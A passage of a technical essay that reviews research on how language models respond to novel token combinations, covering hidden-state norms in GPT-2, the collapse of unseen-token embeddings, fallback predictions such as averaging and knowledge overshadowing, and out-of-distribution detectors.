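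Another result nearly disappeared with more prompts. Korun calculated an entropy that measures how evenly a whitened state's similarities are spread over the 40 clusters. This differs from the entropy of the next-token probabilities and doesn't measure confidence. With the original 15 prompts per type, it separated novel from weak-context prompts in 13 of 20 runs after correction, and novel from ambiguous prompts in six. With 30 prompts per type, it separated the first pair in one run and the second in none.

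He concludes that exposing an accident in the choice of prompts requires new prompts, not just new random seeds. This also applies to the 19 runs with the lowest norm, and to a result in the same paper that he considers genuine. In the 256 directions with the least variance, which together account for under 0.1% of it, novel and ambiguous prompts differed after correction in 16 of 20 runs. But he tested these directions only with the original 15 prompts. On those prompts, the entropy effect had appeared in 18 to 20 of 20 runs in the 16 directions with the most variance, and he now treats that effect as an accident.

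### Whether a low norm means low confidence

Korun suggests that the norm of a hidden state encodes how confident the model is. Some networks do produce smaller features on unfamiliar input, but the rescaling of the final state before the output complicates this reading. In GPT-2 this step is called layer normalisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula, which for one entry of the vector amounts to

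$$\text{LN}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{\sigma(x)}+\beta_i$$

The model subtracts the average of the vector's entries, *x̄*, from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation, σ. It then multiplies by a learned gain γᵢ and adds a learned shift βᵢ. Without the gains and shifts, every state would have a norm of √768, or about 27.7.

Korun very probably measured the states after this step. He describes the recorded state as the one that produced the next-token scores, and the software library he used returns GPT-2's last hidden state already normalised. If so, the step had already removed the state's original norm, and the differences he found come from the gains and shifts.

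For example, the vectors (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and (−0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58) both have a norm of 2. If the gain is 10 for the first entry and 1 for the others, their norms become 17.3 and 6.1. The norms differ only because the vectors pointed in different directions before the gains were applied. A difference in norm after layer normalisation therefore reflects a difference in direction, whereas Korun concludes that the signal of novelty lies in the magnitude of a state rather than its direction.

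A smaller norm at this point could still make the output less certain. GPT-2 computes each score as the dot product of the state and a vocabulary vector, so if the state shrinks by 3.5% and keeps its direction, the differences between scores also shrink by 3.5%. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, this lowers the top probability from 66.5% to 65.5%. However, the states don't keep exactly the same direction, and if the shrinkage is mainly in a part that adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities barely change.

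If he measured the states before layer normalisation, a low norm could even be associated with high confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes "confidence neurons" in the small and medium versions of GPT-2. These neurons add large vectors to the final state, in directions that hardly affect the differences between scores. This raises the state's norm, so layer normalisation scales the rest of the state down more, which makes the probabilities more even and the model less confident.

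Korun does not report the probability of the most likely next token or the entropy of the output in either experiment, although both are easy to calculate. The papers therefore don't show whether GPT-2 was less certain after the novel prompts, or whether its certainty varied with the norm.

### Other differences between the prompts

Of the 60 states per prompt, the first belongs to the prompt's last token and the other 59 belong to tokens that GPT-2 wrote. In a sample continuation of the "xenoplasmic" prompt, GPT-2 wrote a page number, an unexplained abbreviation and several figures in brackets. The average norm therefore mainly reflects the text that follows a technical phrase, and that text could differ from everyday prose even when the phrase is common.

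Korun also did not check whether the phrases were absent from GPT-2's training data, though he considers their absence almost certain. It is less certain for some prompts. "Xenoplasmic refractometry" looks invented, but mathematicians do study Khovanov homology together with categorified quantum groups. With a model such as Pythia, whose training text is public, he could have searched for each phrase.

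Rare words are an obvious alternative explanation, and he lists them as a limitation. None of the weak-context or ambiguous prompts he quotes has a word as rare as "refractometry". The novel prompts are also longer, especially in tokens, because a tokenizer splits words such as "gliotransmitter". Since word frequency, length, subject and novelty all change at once, we can't tell from this comparison which of them causes an effect.

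Some of the added prompts, such as "According to the well-established proof that pi is rational", use fairly common words. A low norm after such prompts would count against the rare-word explanation, but Korun reports only averages over all 30 novel prompts. A false premise also differs from a new combination of technical terms, although Korun counts both as coverage gaps.

Finally, the experiment can't show whether the norm is related to errors, because the prompts are unfinished sentences with no correct continuation and Korun did not label the output as true or false.

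### What happens to tokens that training never uses

The effect of a token's training history is easier to isolate when the token is completely new. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained small transformers on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." The word "mundi" names a shape that all blickets share, while their colours and textures vary. The training data had 32 nouns like "blicket", and Cacioli held out eight others for testing.

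The hidden states for the held-out nouns were almost identical. In layer 6, their average cosine similarity was about 0.999, compared with 0.728 among trained nouns. When Cacioli replaced the held-out nouns' embeddings with those of trained nouns and left the rest of the network unchanged, the similarity fell to 0.735. The nouns were just as new in their sentences as before, so the near-identical states came from the embeddings, not from how the network processed a new combination.

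This affected what the models could learn from context. Cacioli gave them one sentence about a new noun and asked for its shape. The correct shape rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28 among the candidates. But it rose almost as much, to 4.33, when Cacioli gave the same sentence and asked about a different new noun. The models had picked up which shape was mentioned but had not tied it to the noun, as expected if they treat all new nouns alike. Cacioli's main test is less informative because the models were asked for a new noun's shape without any example. They scored 50 to 52%, the best that any learner could expect from guessing between two shapes.

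Cacioli attributes the near-identical states to embeddings that training never updated. That can't be the whole explanation, because such embeddings would keep their random starting values, and random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly at right angles to each other. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) give a better explanation in *To See the Unseen*. Many transformers, including Cacioli's, use the same vector to read a token and to compute its output score. Each training step raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of the others. A token that never occurs is never correct, so training only lowers its score, which pushes the vectors of all unseen tokens in nearly the same direction.

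Lazić and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the vectors also move closer together. For the vectors *W*ᵢ and *W*ⱼ of two unseen tokens, one step of gradient descent gives

$$\|W_j^{(t+1)}-W_i^{(t+1)}\| \le (1-\lambda\eta+\eta r^2 p)\,\|W_j^{(t)}-W_i^{(t)}\|$$

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, *r* is the largest possible norm of the final hidden state, and *p* is the highest probability the model gives to either token on the training data. The distance shrinks whenever *r*²*p* is smaller than λ. Layer normalisation bounds *r*, and *p* approaches zero as the model learns that these tokens never occur.

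The proof covers plain gradient descent, but developers usually train transformers with AdamW instead. Lazić and colleagues found that unseen tokens also became much more similar to one another than other tokens did under AdamW, even with no weight decay. Shifting vectors by the same amount in the same direction can make them more similar without bringing them any closer together. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and adding (10, 10) to both raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.995 without changing the distance between them.

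### How the collapse affects reasoning, and how to repair it

Lazić and colleagues tested the consequences with logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" Each letter stood for a token drawn at random from a fixed set, and the model wrote out its inferences before answering. The vocabulary also had 100 tokens that never occurred in training. The rules of logic apply to any symbol, so a model that had learned them in general form should be able to apply them to these tokens too.

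A standard transformer failed when even one symbol was an unseen token. It had learned never to write such tokens, so it skipped them or replaced them with familiar ones. In one example, a rule began with "If enchanting then" and ended with the unseen token. The model copied the rule as "If enchanting then perfect", drew the wrong inference and answered no. Its output was well-formed, so a reader who saw only the reasoning would not have noticed anything unusual.

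The researchers combined several repairs, including copy attention, which lets the model add the embedding of an input token directly to its final state. With training problems drawn from 9,600 different symbols, copy attention was enough for problems with a single unseen token, but not for problems where every symbol was unseen. The researchers attribute this failure at least partly to the collapse, because the model has to tell several nearly identical vectors apart.

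Models could also handle problems made up entirely of unseen tokens if the researchers froze all embeddings at their random starting values or reset them every 100 steps. Copy attention improved the results or reduced the variety of symbols needed. Freezing or resetting the embeddings keeps the vectors distinct, but it also prevents training from gradually lowering the scores of unseen tokens, so these results don't show how much of the failure comes from the collapse alone. When the researchers reset the embeddings only during the first 10,000 steps, the vectors of the unseen tokens later collapsed to a cosine similarity of about 0.9. This made the task harder but not impossible, since models with copy attention still did well unless they had trained on the smallest set of symbols.

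Fixed embeddings aren't practical for a general language model, because they made predictions of ordinary web text considerably worse. Large models also show a milder form of the collapse. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use, and Lazić and colleagues compared the embeddings of these tokens with those of 100 ordinary tokens.

| Average cosine similarity | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
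|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused tokens | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary tokens | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

When they fine-tuned the smallest of these models on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with adjectives or letters as symbols, but needed about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens.

### Separating the tokens from their combination

In a smaller experiment, Lazić and colleagues used the same kind of logic problem to test new combinations of familiar tokens. Each symbol was now a string of letters such as "qwert", with one token per letter. They trained models on half the strings and tested them on the other half. Every letter had occurred in training, so there was no collapse, and the models did well on new strings of the lengths they had trained on. They did worse on strings one letter longer. Models trained on strings of up to two or three letters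 often cut the longer strings short, and models trained on strings of up to four or five letters had trouble with strings that began alike.

An unseen token therefore made the standard model fail at a task it could usually do with an unseen string of familiar tokens. The researchers did not compare hidden states for new and familiar strings, so these could still differ even when the model answers correctly.

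GPT-2's tokenizer builds words such as "xenoplasmic" from pieces that also occur in other words, so Korun's prompts should not cause a full collapse. Rare pieces may still have poorly trained embeddings, which affect the hidden states after them. The norm effect Korun finds in the embeddings comes entirely from the choice of tokens. The one he finds in the hidden states could come from the tokens, their combination or the style of the text that follows, and his prompts can't separate these causes.

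A better test would exchange words between familiar phrases. "Late-Holocene pollen" and "thalamocortical oscillations" are ordinary terms in their fields, while "late-Holocene oscillations" and "thalamocortical pollen" are much less likely. Both pairs contain exactly the same words. If *N* is the norm of the final state at the end of a phrase, before GPT-2 writes anything, the effect of the combination is

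$$\Delta = N_{\text{Holocene, oscillations}} + N_{\text{thalamocortical, pollen}} - N_{\text{Holocene, pollen}} - N_{\text{thalamocortical, oscillations}}$$

If each word raised or lowered the norm by a fixed amount, those amounts would cancel and Δ would be zero. An experimenter could search a public training corpus to confirm which phrases are new, then repeat the test with a few hundred sets of words, counting each set as one observation. A consistently negative Δ would be evidence that the combination itself lowers the norm.

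## What a network outputs when no learned rule fits

Researchers have described three ways a network can respond when it has learned no rule for combining the parts of an input. It may output roughly the average of its training answers, add up what it has learned about the separate parts, or give the answer to a more common input that shares some of the parts. The network's expected confidence and the expected norm of its hidden states depend on which fallback it uses.

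### The average of the training answers

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs unlike the training data. The less familiar the inputs were, the closer the outputs came to a single fixed output. This was often close to the optimal constant solution, the best output for a network that has to answer without seeing the input:

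$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here *y*₁ to *y*_N are the training answers and ℒ is the loss that training minimises. For squared error, the solution is the average answer. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories or tokens, the solution gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training data. With 70 cat pictures and 30 dog pictures, it gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%.

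| Training data | Less familiar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small pictures of objects | The same kinds of picture, artificially corrupted |
| ImageNet, pictures of objects | Sketches and other artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome, product images of furniture | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS, two datasets of living and non-living things | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| SkinLesionPixels, medical images | Patients from other countries |
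| UTKFace, faces with ages | Blurred faces |
| WILDS Amazon, product reviews | Reviews by other users |

To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The score ranged from 0.5, when the classifier could not tell the two apart, to 1, when it always could. As this score rose, the tested network's outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution for all three loss functions.

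None of these tests isolates a new combination of familiar parts. The OfficeHome networks, for example, trained only on product images, so clip art itself was new to them. A clip-art chair would be a new combination of familiar parts only if the training data had included chairs in other styles and other objects in clip art.

The reviews are the only text data, and they were classified by DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews by other users that DistilBERT got wrong. Networks tend to be less confident in wrong answers even on familiar data, so this selection alone could have moved the outputs towards the average. The text result is therefore weak evidence that unfamiliarity caused the move.

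### Why the outputs drift

Each layer of a network multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and usually adds a bias, a set of learned numbers that are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues propose that unfamiliar inputs produce features that give small values when multiplied by the weights, so the input's influence shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine the output.

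Suppose a classifier's last layer has a bias of 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". A familiar picture of a dog adds −3 to the "cat" score and 3 to the "dog" score.

| Size of the features | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −2 | 3 | 99% dog |
| One sixth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% each |
| One tenth | 0.7 | 0.3 | 60% cat |
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 73% cat |

As the features steadily shrink, confidence in the top answer falls from 99% to 50% and then rises to 73%.

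Kang and colleagues checked each part of this explanation in image classifiers. When they rotated digits or added noise to pictures, the weighted features in later layers became smaller, and less of each feature vector lay in the directions that the weights amplify most. They also calculated the network's output with the features in a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the optimal constant solution. They found similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, which transformers also use. For a simplified type of deep network, they proved that the output becomes small if the features miss one particular direction in any layer.

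A network's features can keep their usual size on a new combination of familiar parts if the hidden state for the combination is roughly the sum of the states for its parts. This is because the weights have already learned to respond to each part.

Some unfamiliar inputs even produce larger features. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate ages from faces, then added random black and white specks to the pictures. The features grew, and the network predicted higher ages. The researchers suggest that the network responded to uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. Digits they altered to fool a classifier also produced larger features, and the classifier's outputs moved away from the average.

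By contrast, *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof that networks with ReLU units can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Such a network computes a linear function in each region of its input space, and the outermost regions have no end, so the difference between two scores can keep growing as the input moves outwards. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Kang and colleagues, which covers only inputs of limited size. A language model takes its input vectors from a fixed vocabulary, so a new combination of tokens does not move the input outwards without limit.

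### How confident an average answer is

An average answer can be confident or uncertain, depending on how common each answer is in training.

| Training answers | Highest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Four answers with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10% | 0.70 | 1.4 bits |
| 2,000 equally common answers | 0.0005 | 11.0 bits |

In the first case, a network that ignores its input still gives one answer a probability of 70%. It is well calibrated if that answer is right for 70% of the test inputs. But it gives every input the same confidence, so its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 50%.

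The second case resembles the graph of 2,000 entities that Wang and colleagues used for chained facts. If their network had defaulted to the average answer for the question about Ana's teacher, it would have spread its output almost evenly over the entities, and a simple entropy threshold would have detected the failure.

### A language model's average for unfamiliar questions

The average over all of a language model's training text would be a list of common tokens such as commas and "the", which is clearly not what models write when they lack an answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a narrower average. During fine-tuning, a model meets some questions that its pretraining doesn't help it answer. It can still reduce its loss on them by learning which answers are common among such questions. Kang and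 colleagues call this a "blind guess":

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here *D*_unf is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples and *s*ᵢ is the training answer to question *x*ᵢ. The formula has the same form as the one for the optimal constant solution but leaves out the familiar examples.

They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model, when shown a few solved examples, gave the right answer a low probability. They then fine-tuned two models, each on a different set of training data. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly across A to D for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. In the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the correct answers to the unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B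 and C.

Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's average probabilities approached 25% for each letter. The second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, even when the right answer was A or D. An average over all the training answers would have given A and D some probability too, so the unfamiliar training examples determined the model's output on unfamiliar questions.

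These probabilities are averages over many questions, so they don't show how confident the models were in individual answers. The same is true of the average losses that Balesni and colleagues compared.

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 to judge whether an answer to a question was correct. In the training data, half the answers to familiar questions were correct, and all the answers to unfamiliar questions were. On unfamiliar test questions, the model moved towards judging every answer correct, including the wrong ones. The unfamiliar training examples all had the same label, so their average was that label and the model's fallback prediction was nearly certain.

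A developer can use this dependence on training data to choose a safer fallback. When Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar questions in the TriviaQA dataset with "I don't know", the fine-tuned model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels whether or not the questions were unfamiliar, the model's use of the reply did not depend on familiarity.

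Rewards can have the same effect. In a version of the MMLU task that let the model abstain, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four letters then earns

$$0.25\times 2 - 0.75\times 3 = -1.75$$

points on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining cost 3 points, and increasingly abstained when it cost nothing.

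In these experiments, a language model fell back on an average when it lacked the knowledge to answer. They did not test questions that require combining known facts in a new way. Kang and colleagues say their account covers entirely unfamiliar examples, and they leave partly familiar ones to later work. The question about Ana is partly familiar because the network knows both facts.

Their study of Llama 2 also doesn't measure the norms of hidden states. The shrinking-feature explanation doesn't directly apply to this model because its layers have no bias terms. If the model's output drifts towards an average, the constant part of that output must come from elsewhere in the network.

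### Adding up familiar parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, study new combinations directly. Their theory covers kernel models, which predict an answer from the similarity between the input and each training example:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,K(x, x_i)$$

*K* is the similarity between two inputs, and training sets the weights *a*ᵢ. Some very wide neural networks behave like kernel models because their internal representations barely change during training.

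The theory assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square, and less similar to a blue square. It follows that the model's output is a sum of values, one for each part and one for each combination of parts that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. For an input with two parts,

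$$f = f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2)\ \text{on seen pairs},\qquad f = f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)\ \text{on new pairs}$$

The value *f*₁₂ lets the model memorise any answer for a pair it has seen. A new pair has no such value, so the model can only add the values of its parts. Suppose training covers three of the four cells in this table:

| | Second part is 0 | Second part is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First part is 0 | 0 | 1 |
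| First part is 1 | 1 | unseen |

Suppose a model has seen that 0 and 0 give 0, and that 0 and 1 give 1 in either order. If it adds the separate effects of the two parts, it predicts 2 for 1 and 1. That is correct if the rule is addition, but not if the rule is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when the parts differ and 0 when they are the same. The three seen examples fit both rules equally well, so the prediction depends on the model's tendency to add.

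An additive model can also be overconfident. Suppose a classifier chooses between the answers "zero" and "one", and it scores "one" 3 points below "zero" in the first cell and 3 points above it in the other two seen cells. It then gives each right answer a probability of 95%. If the classifier is purely additive, the difference in the fourth cell is 3 + 3 − (−3) = 9 points, and it gives "one" a probability of 99.99%. If the rule is exclusive-or, "one" is wrong, and the classifier has given it a higher probability than it gave any right answer in training.

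Kernel models often give new pairs a smaller value than the sum of the parts, because they store some of what they learn under the training pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In one example, each part stands for a number from −4 to 4, the answer is the sum, and every training pair includes a zero. If the representation devotes 40% to each part and 20% to the pair, the model stores two thirds of each number under the part and one third under the pair. For the new pair 3 and 2, it predicts 3.33 instead of 5.

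They trained three kinds of image network, including transformers, on pairs of pictures and found the same pattern. The networks' predictions for new pairs rose in proportion to the right answers but were too small, and an additive model predicted the networks' outputs well. They have not tested the theory on large language models, but some results on chained facts fit it, such as the additive shortcut that Lin and colleagues found in GPT-2.

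The theory can't be used to determine whether new combinations have smaller hidden states. If similarity depends only on the number of shared parts, every input is equally similar to itself, so every input's vector has the same norm, though the output may still be smaller for a new pair.

### When one part dominates

Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested a task in which one part of the input is misleading. Each input has a context and two features. The first feature decides the category in context 1, and the second decides it in context 2. In the hardest version, they withheld every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second feature indicates category 1. As a result, two thirds of the training inputs in context 1 belong to category 1, and two thirds of those in context 2 belong to category 2.

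A model that uses only the context gets two thirds of the training data right but every withheld input wrong. Kernel models either solved all the withheld inputs or failed on all of them, depending on how their representation weighted the parts. The image networks scored below chance, which suggests that they relied on the context.

Language models can make a similar error when part of a prompt strongly suggests a familiar answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied chained facts. If a prompt contains the conditions *A* and *B*, then *A* overshadows *B* when

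$$p(y\mid A,B)\simeq p(y\mid A)$$

so the model answers as if *B* were missing. For example, a model that has often read "Happy New Year" and rarely "Happy Groundhog Day" might continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, to name outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training data and none of female ones. But the list also included Fei-Fei Li, who fits the description, so the lack of counted mentions doesn't show that the model had no relevant knowledge.

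### How often the common answer wins

In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts in which one kind of prompt was 10 to 100 times as common as another. In the negation task, the common prompts ask questions such as who *is* a renowned physicist, and the rare ones ask who is *not*. They report a relative rate, which is the share of rare prompts that get the common answer divided by the share of common prompts that the model answers correctly. If these shares are 45% and 90%, the relative rate is 50%.

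| Relative rate of the common answer on rare prompts | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, dates of events | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, dates of events | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, negation | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-410M, random token sequences | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, random token sequences | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

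The rate rose with the imbalance and was generally higher in larger models. In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on random token sequences and fitted the rate *R* as

$$R(P) = \alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where *P* is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and *P*_c are constants. Under this formula, going from 10:1 to 100:1 raises the rate as much as going from 2:1 to 20:1. The rate also rose with the logarithm of model size, and with the length of the whole prompt relative to the part that distinguishes it. When the researchers used these formulas to predict the rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, they were off by 8.0% of the actual rate on average.

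Zhang and colleagues found an example of the effect of length in GPT-4o. When they asked how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box was to be alive, the model answered 0%. When they described the contents of the box at greater length, it answered 50%, the usual answer to the familiar puzzle, in which the cat starts out alive. This comparison uses only one pair of prompts.

In the fine-tuning experiments, the models failed on rare combinations that they had already seen in training. They would probably treat an unseen combination the same way, but these experiments don't test that. The small transformers of Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence, because they answered the unseen pair F1 F1 as if it were the familiar pair F1 F2.

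### Confidence when one condition overshadows another

Both papers on overshadowing count wrong answers but don't report the probabilities the models assigned to them. The definition implies that if 100 training examples containing *A* have the common answer and one has a rare answer, a model that ignores *B* should give the common answer a probability of 100/101, or 99%. At a ratio of 10:1, it should give 91%. The network is again using an average, but only over inputs that share the dominant part, so its confidence could be very high even if thousands of answers were equally common in the training data as a whole.

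Comparing a model's outputs for two versions of a prompt could be a better warning of errors than its confidence. The 2024 paper describes a detector that removes one token at a time from the prompt and checks whether the output probabilities change. If they hardly change when it removes "not", the model is probably ignoring that word. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 42% to 84% across models and tasks.

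Even the higher scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common the errors were. On the random sequences, Llama 2 gave the common answer 81% of the time on average. If 81% of the detector's test prompts led to errors, flagging every prompt would have given an F1 score of about 90%, higher than any score the detector reached.

Neither paper measures the norm of hidden states, though *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) does trace how attention heads carry the competing pieces of knowledge.

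### How to tell the three fallbacks apart

| Fallback | Expected confidence | Expected norm | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | The share of the most common answer | Smaller, if features shrink | Llama 2's probabilities on unfamiliar questions |
| Sum of familiar parts | High if the parts favour the same answer, low if they conflict | The same, by assumption | Little direct evidence |
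| Answer to a more common input | About as high as for that input | No clear prediction | Error rates of Llama 2, Pythia and other models |

There is a reason to expect smaller hidden states only if the network outputs the average answer, and the evidence for that reason comes from image classifiers. Korun measured slightly smaller hidden-state norms in GPT-2 after technical phrases. An average answer could explain this, but so could the presence of rare tokens.

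An experimenter could compare all three in one small transformer. Suppose the first part of each input is *a*₁ or *a*₂, the second is *b*₁ or *b*₂, and the answers are the tokens X, Y and Z:

| | *b*₁ | *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | X, 80% of examples | Z, 5% of examples |
| *a*₂ | Y, 15% of examples | unseen |

On the unseen input, a network that falls back on the average gives X a probability of 80%. If *a*₂ overshadows *b*₂, the network answers Y with near certainty, because Y is the only answer that appeared with *a*₂ in training. If the network adds scores, and on each seen input the right answer scores 3 and the others score 0, then on the unseen input Y and Z score 3 each and X scores −3. Y and Z therefore each get a probability of about 50%.

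The experimenter could repeat this with many sets of tokens, balance how often each token occurs, and measure the norm of the hidden states on the same inputs. If the network outputs X and its hidden states have a smaller norm than on seen inputs, that would support the shrinking-feature explanation for new combinations. If it outputs Y with near certainty and its hidden states have their usual norm, the experimenter could not tell from either confidence or norm that the combination was new.

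## Can general detectors of unfamiliar input recognise a new combination?

Engineers often want a system to recognise requests it was not built for, such as a cooking question sent to a bank's chatbot. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, using "out-of-distribution" loosely for anything from a different source than the training data. Their detectors use more information than a norm or a single probability, and they make almost no mistakes on some collections of text. But a detector could catch the cooking question because it contains words that banking questions don't, and still miss a new combination made only of familiar parts.

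### Likelihood, likelihood ratios and distance

The likelihood of a text is the product of the probabilities that a language model gives to the text's tokens. A likelihood detector flags texts with a low likelihood. It scores the input, whereas confidence concerns the model's answer.

As with confidence in long answers, length alone lowers the likelihood. Suppose a model fine-tuned on legal documents gives each token of a 100-token contract clause a probability of 50%, and each token of a 10-token remark about football a probability of 10%. The likelihoods are about 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰, so the football remark looks much more familiar. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same text:

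$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

If the model before fine-tuning gives a probability of 40% to each token of the clause and 20% to each token of the remark, the remark now stands out. The ratio is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, for the clause and 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, for the remark.

A Mahalanobis detector uses hidden states instead. It measures how far an input's state lies from the average training state, scaled by how much the training states vary in each direction. When the training examples have class labels, it usually measures the distance to the nearest class average.

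Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared such detectors on text in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. They are separate from the two Zhang groups that studied chained facts and overshadowing. The likelihoods in the table come from Llama 2 7B. The last column shows results from their reproduction of Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, which needs labelled training examples.

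| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood, AUROC | Likelihood ratio, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.8% | 100.0% | |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 6.3% | 100.0% | |
| Newsgroup posts | Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 75.5% | 100.0% | |
| Requests to an assistant (ROSTD) | Other requests | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
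| Requests of five kinds (SNIPS) | Requests about weather and restaurants | 91.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Requests of 150 kinds (CLINC150) | Other requests | 82.1% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

An AUROC of 0.8% means the likelihood nearly always ranked the film-review sentences as more familiar than the newsgroup posts. The posts are much longer, which produces the same reversal as in the football example.

The ratio also has weaknesses. It relies on unfamiliar text being ordinary language, which the pretrained model predicts well. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, and on these the ratio reached an AUROC of 86.6%, compared with 96.0% for the plain likelihood. It scored only 13% at recognising general yes-or-no questions sent to a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 75% by having the model answer first and computing the ratio for the answer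 given the question. But with a legal model and the same yes-or-no questions, that version scored 13%, while the ratio for the answer alone scored 89%. A user who doesn't know what the unfamiliar questions will be like can't tell in advance which version to use.

These tests provide little evidence about recombined parts, because a detector can recognise a weather request from its vocabulary. To recognise a new pair of familiar words, a detector would need a different comparison model, one that gives familiar parts a high probability in any combination. As Zhang and colleagues describe, Gangal and colleagues came close to this in 2020 with a background model trained on random combinations of words. Its AUROCs were 88 to 98% on the three sets of requests, but those tests also used changes of topic.

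For a pair of words *a* and *b*, such a ratio would be

$$\frac{p(a)\,p(b)}{p(a,b)}$$

If two words each have a probability of one in a thousand, the product is one in a million. If the model gives the pair a probability of one in 100 million, the ratio of the product to the pair's probability is 100. This ratio improves on the plain likelihood because the rarity of the individual words cancels out. However, a model that has learned how colour words work may give "brown cat" about the probability its parts suggest, so the ratio would be close to 1 even if the phrase never occurred in training. A high ratio could also just mean that the phrase is implausible.

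Likelihood has the same limitation in membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts, so a low loss is some evidence that the model has seen a text. But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is, and a model that generalises well has a low loss on unseen text too. Even a perfect membership test would not identify the new combinations that a model handles badly, because models handle many new strings well.

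### Familiar features in a new arrangement

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't fix the underlying problem, because these detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different source. A distance detector measures whether the input has unusual features, and an uncertainty detector measures whether the model is undecided between the labels it knows.

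In one experiment, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Training had never required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network produced overlapping states for the two. In this case the information was missing from the state, so no other distance measure could have recovered it.

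Likelihood detectors have a different problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input *x* is unfamiliar depends on two likelihoods:

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} \propto \frac{p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}$$

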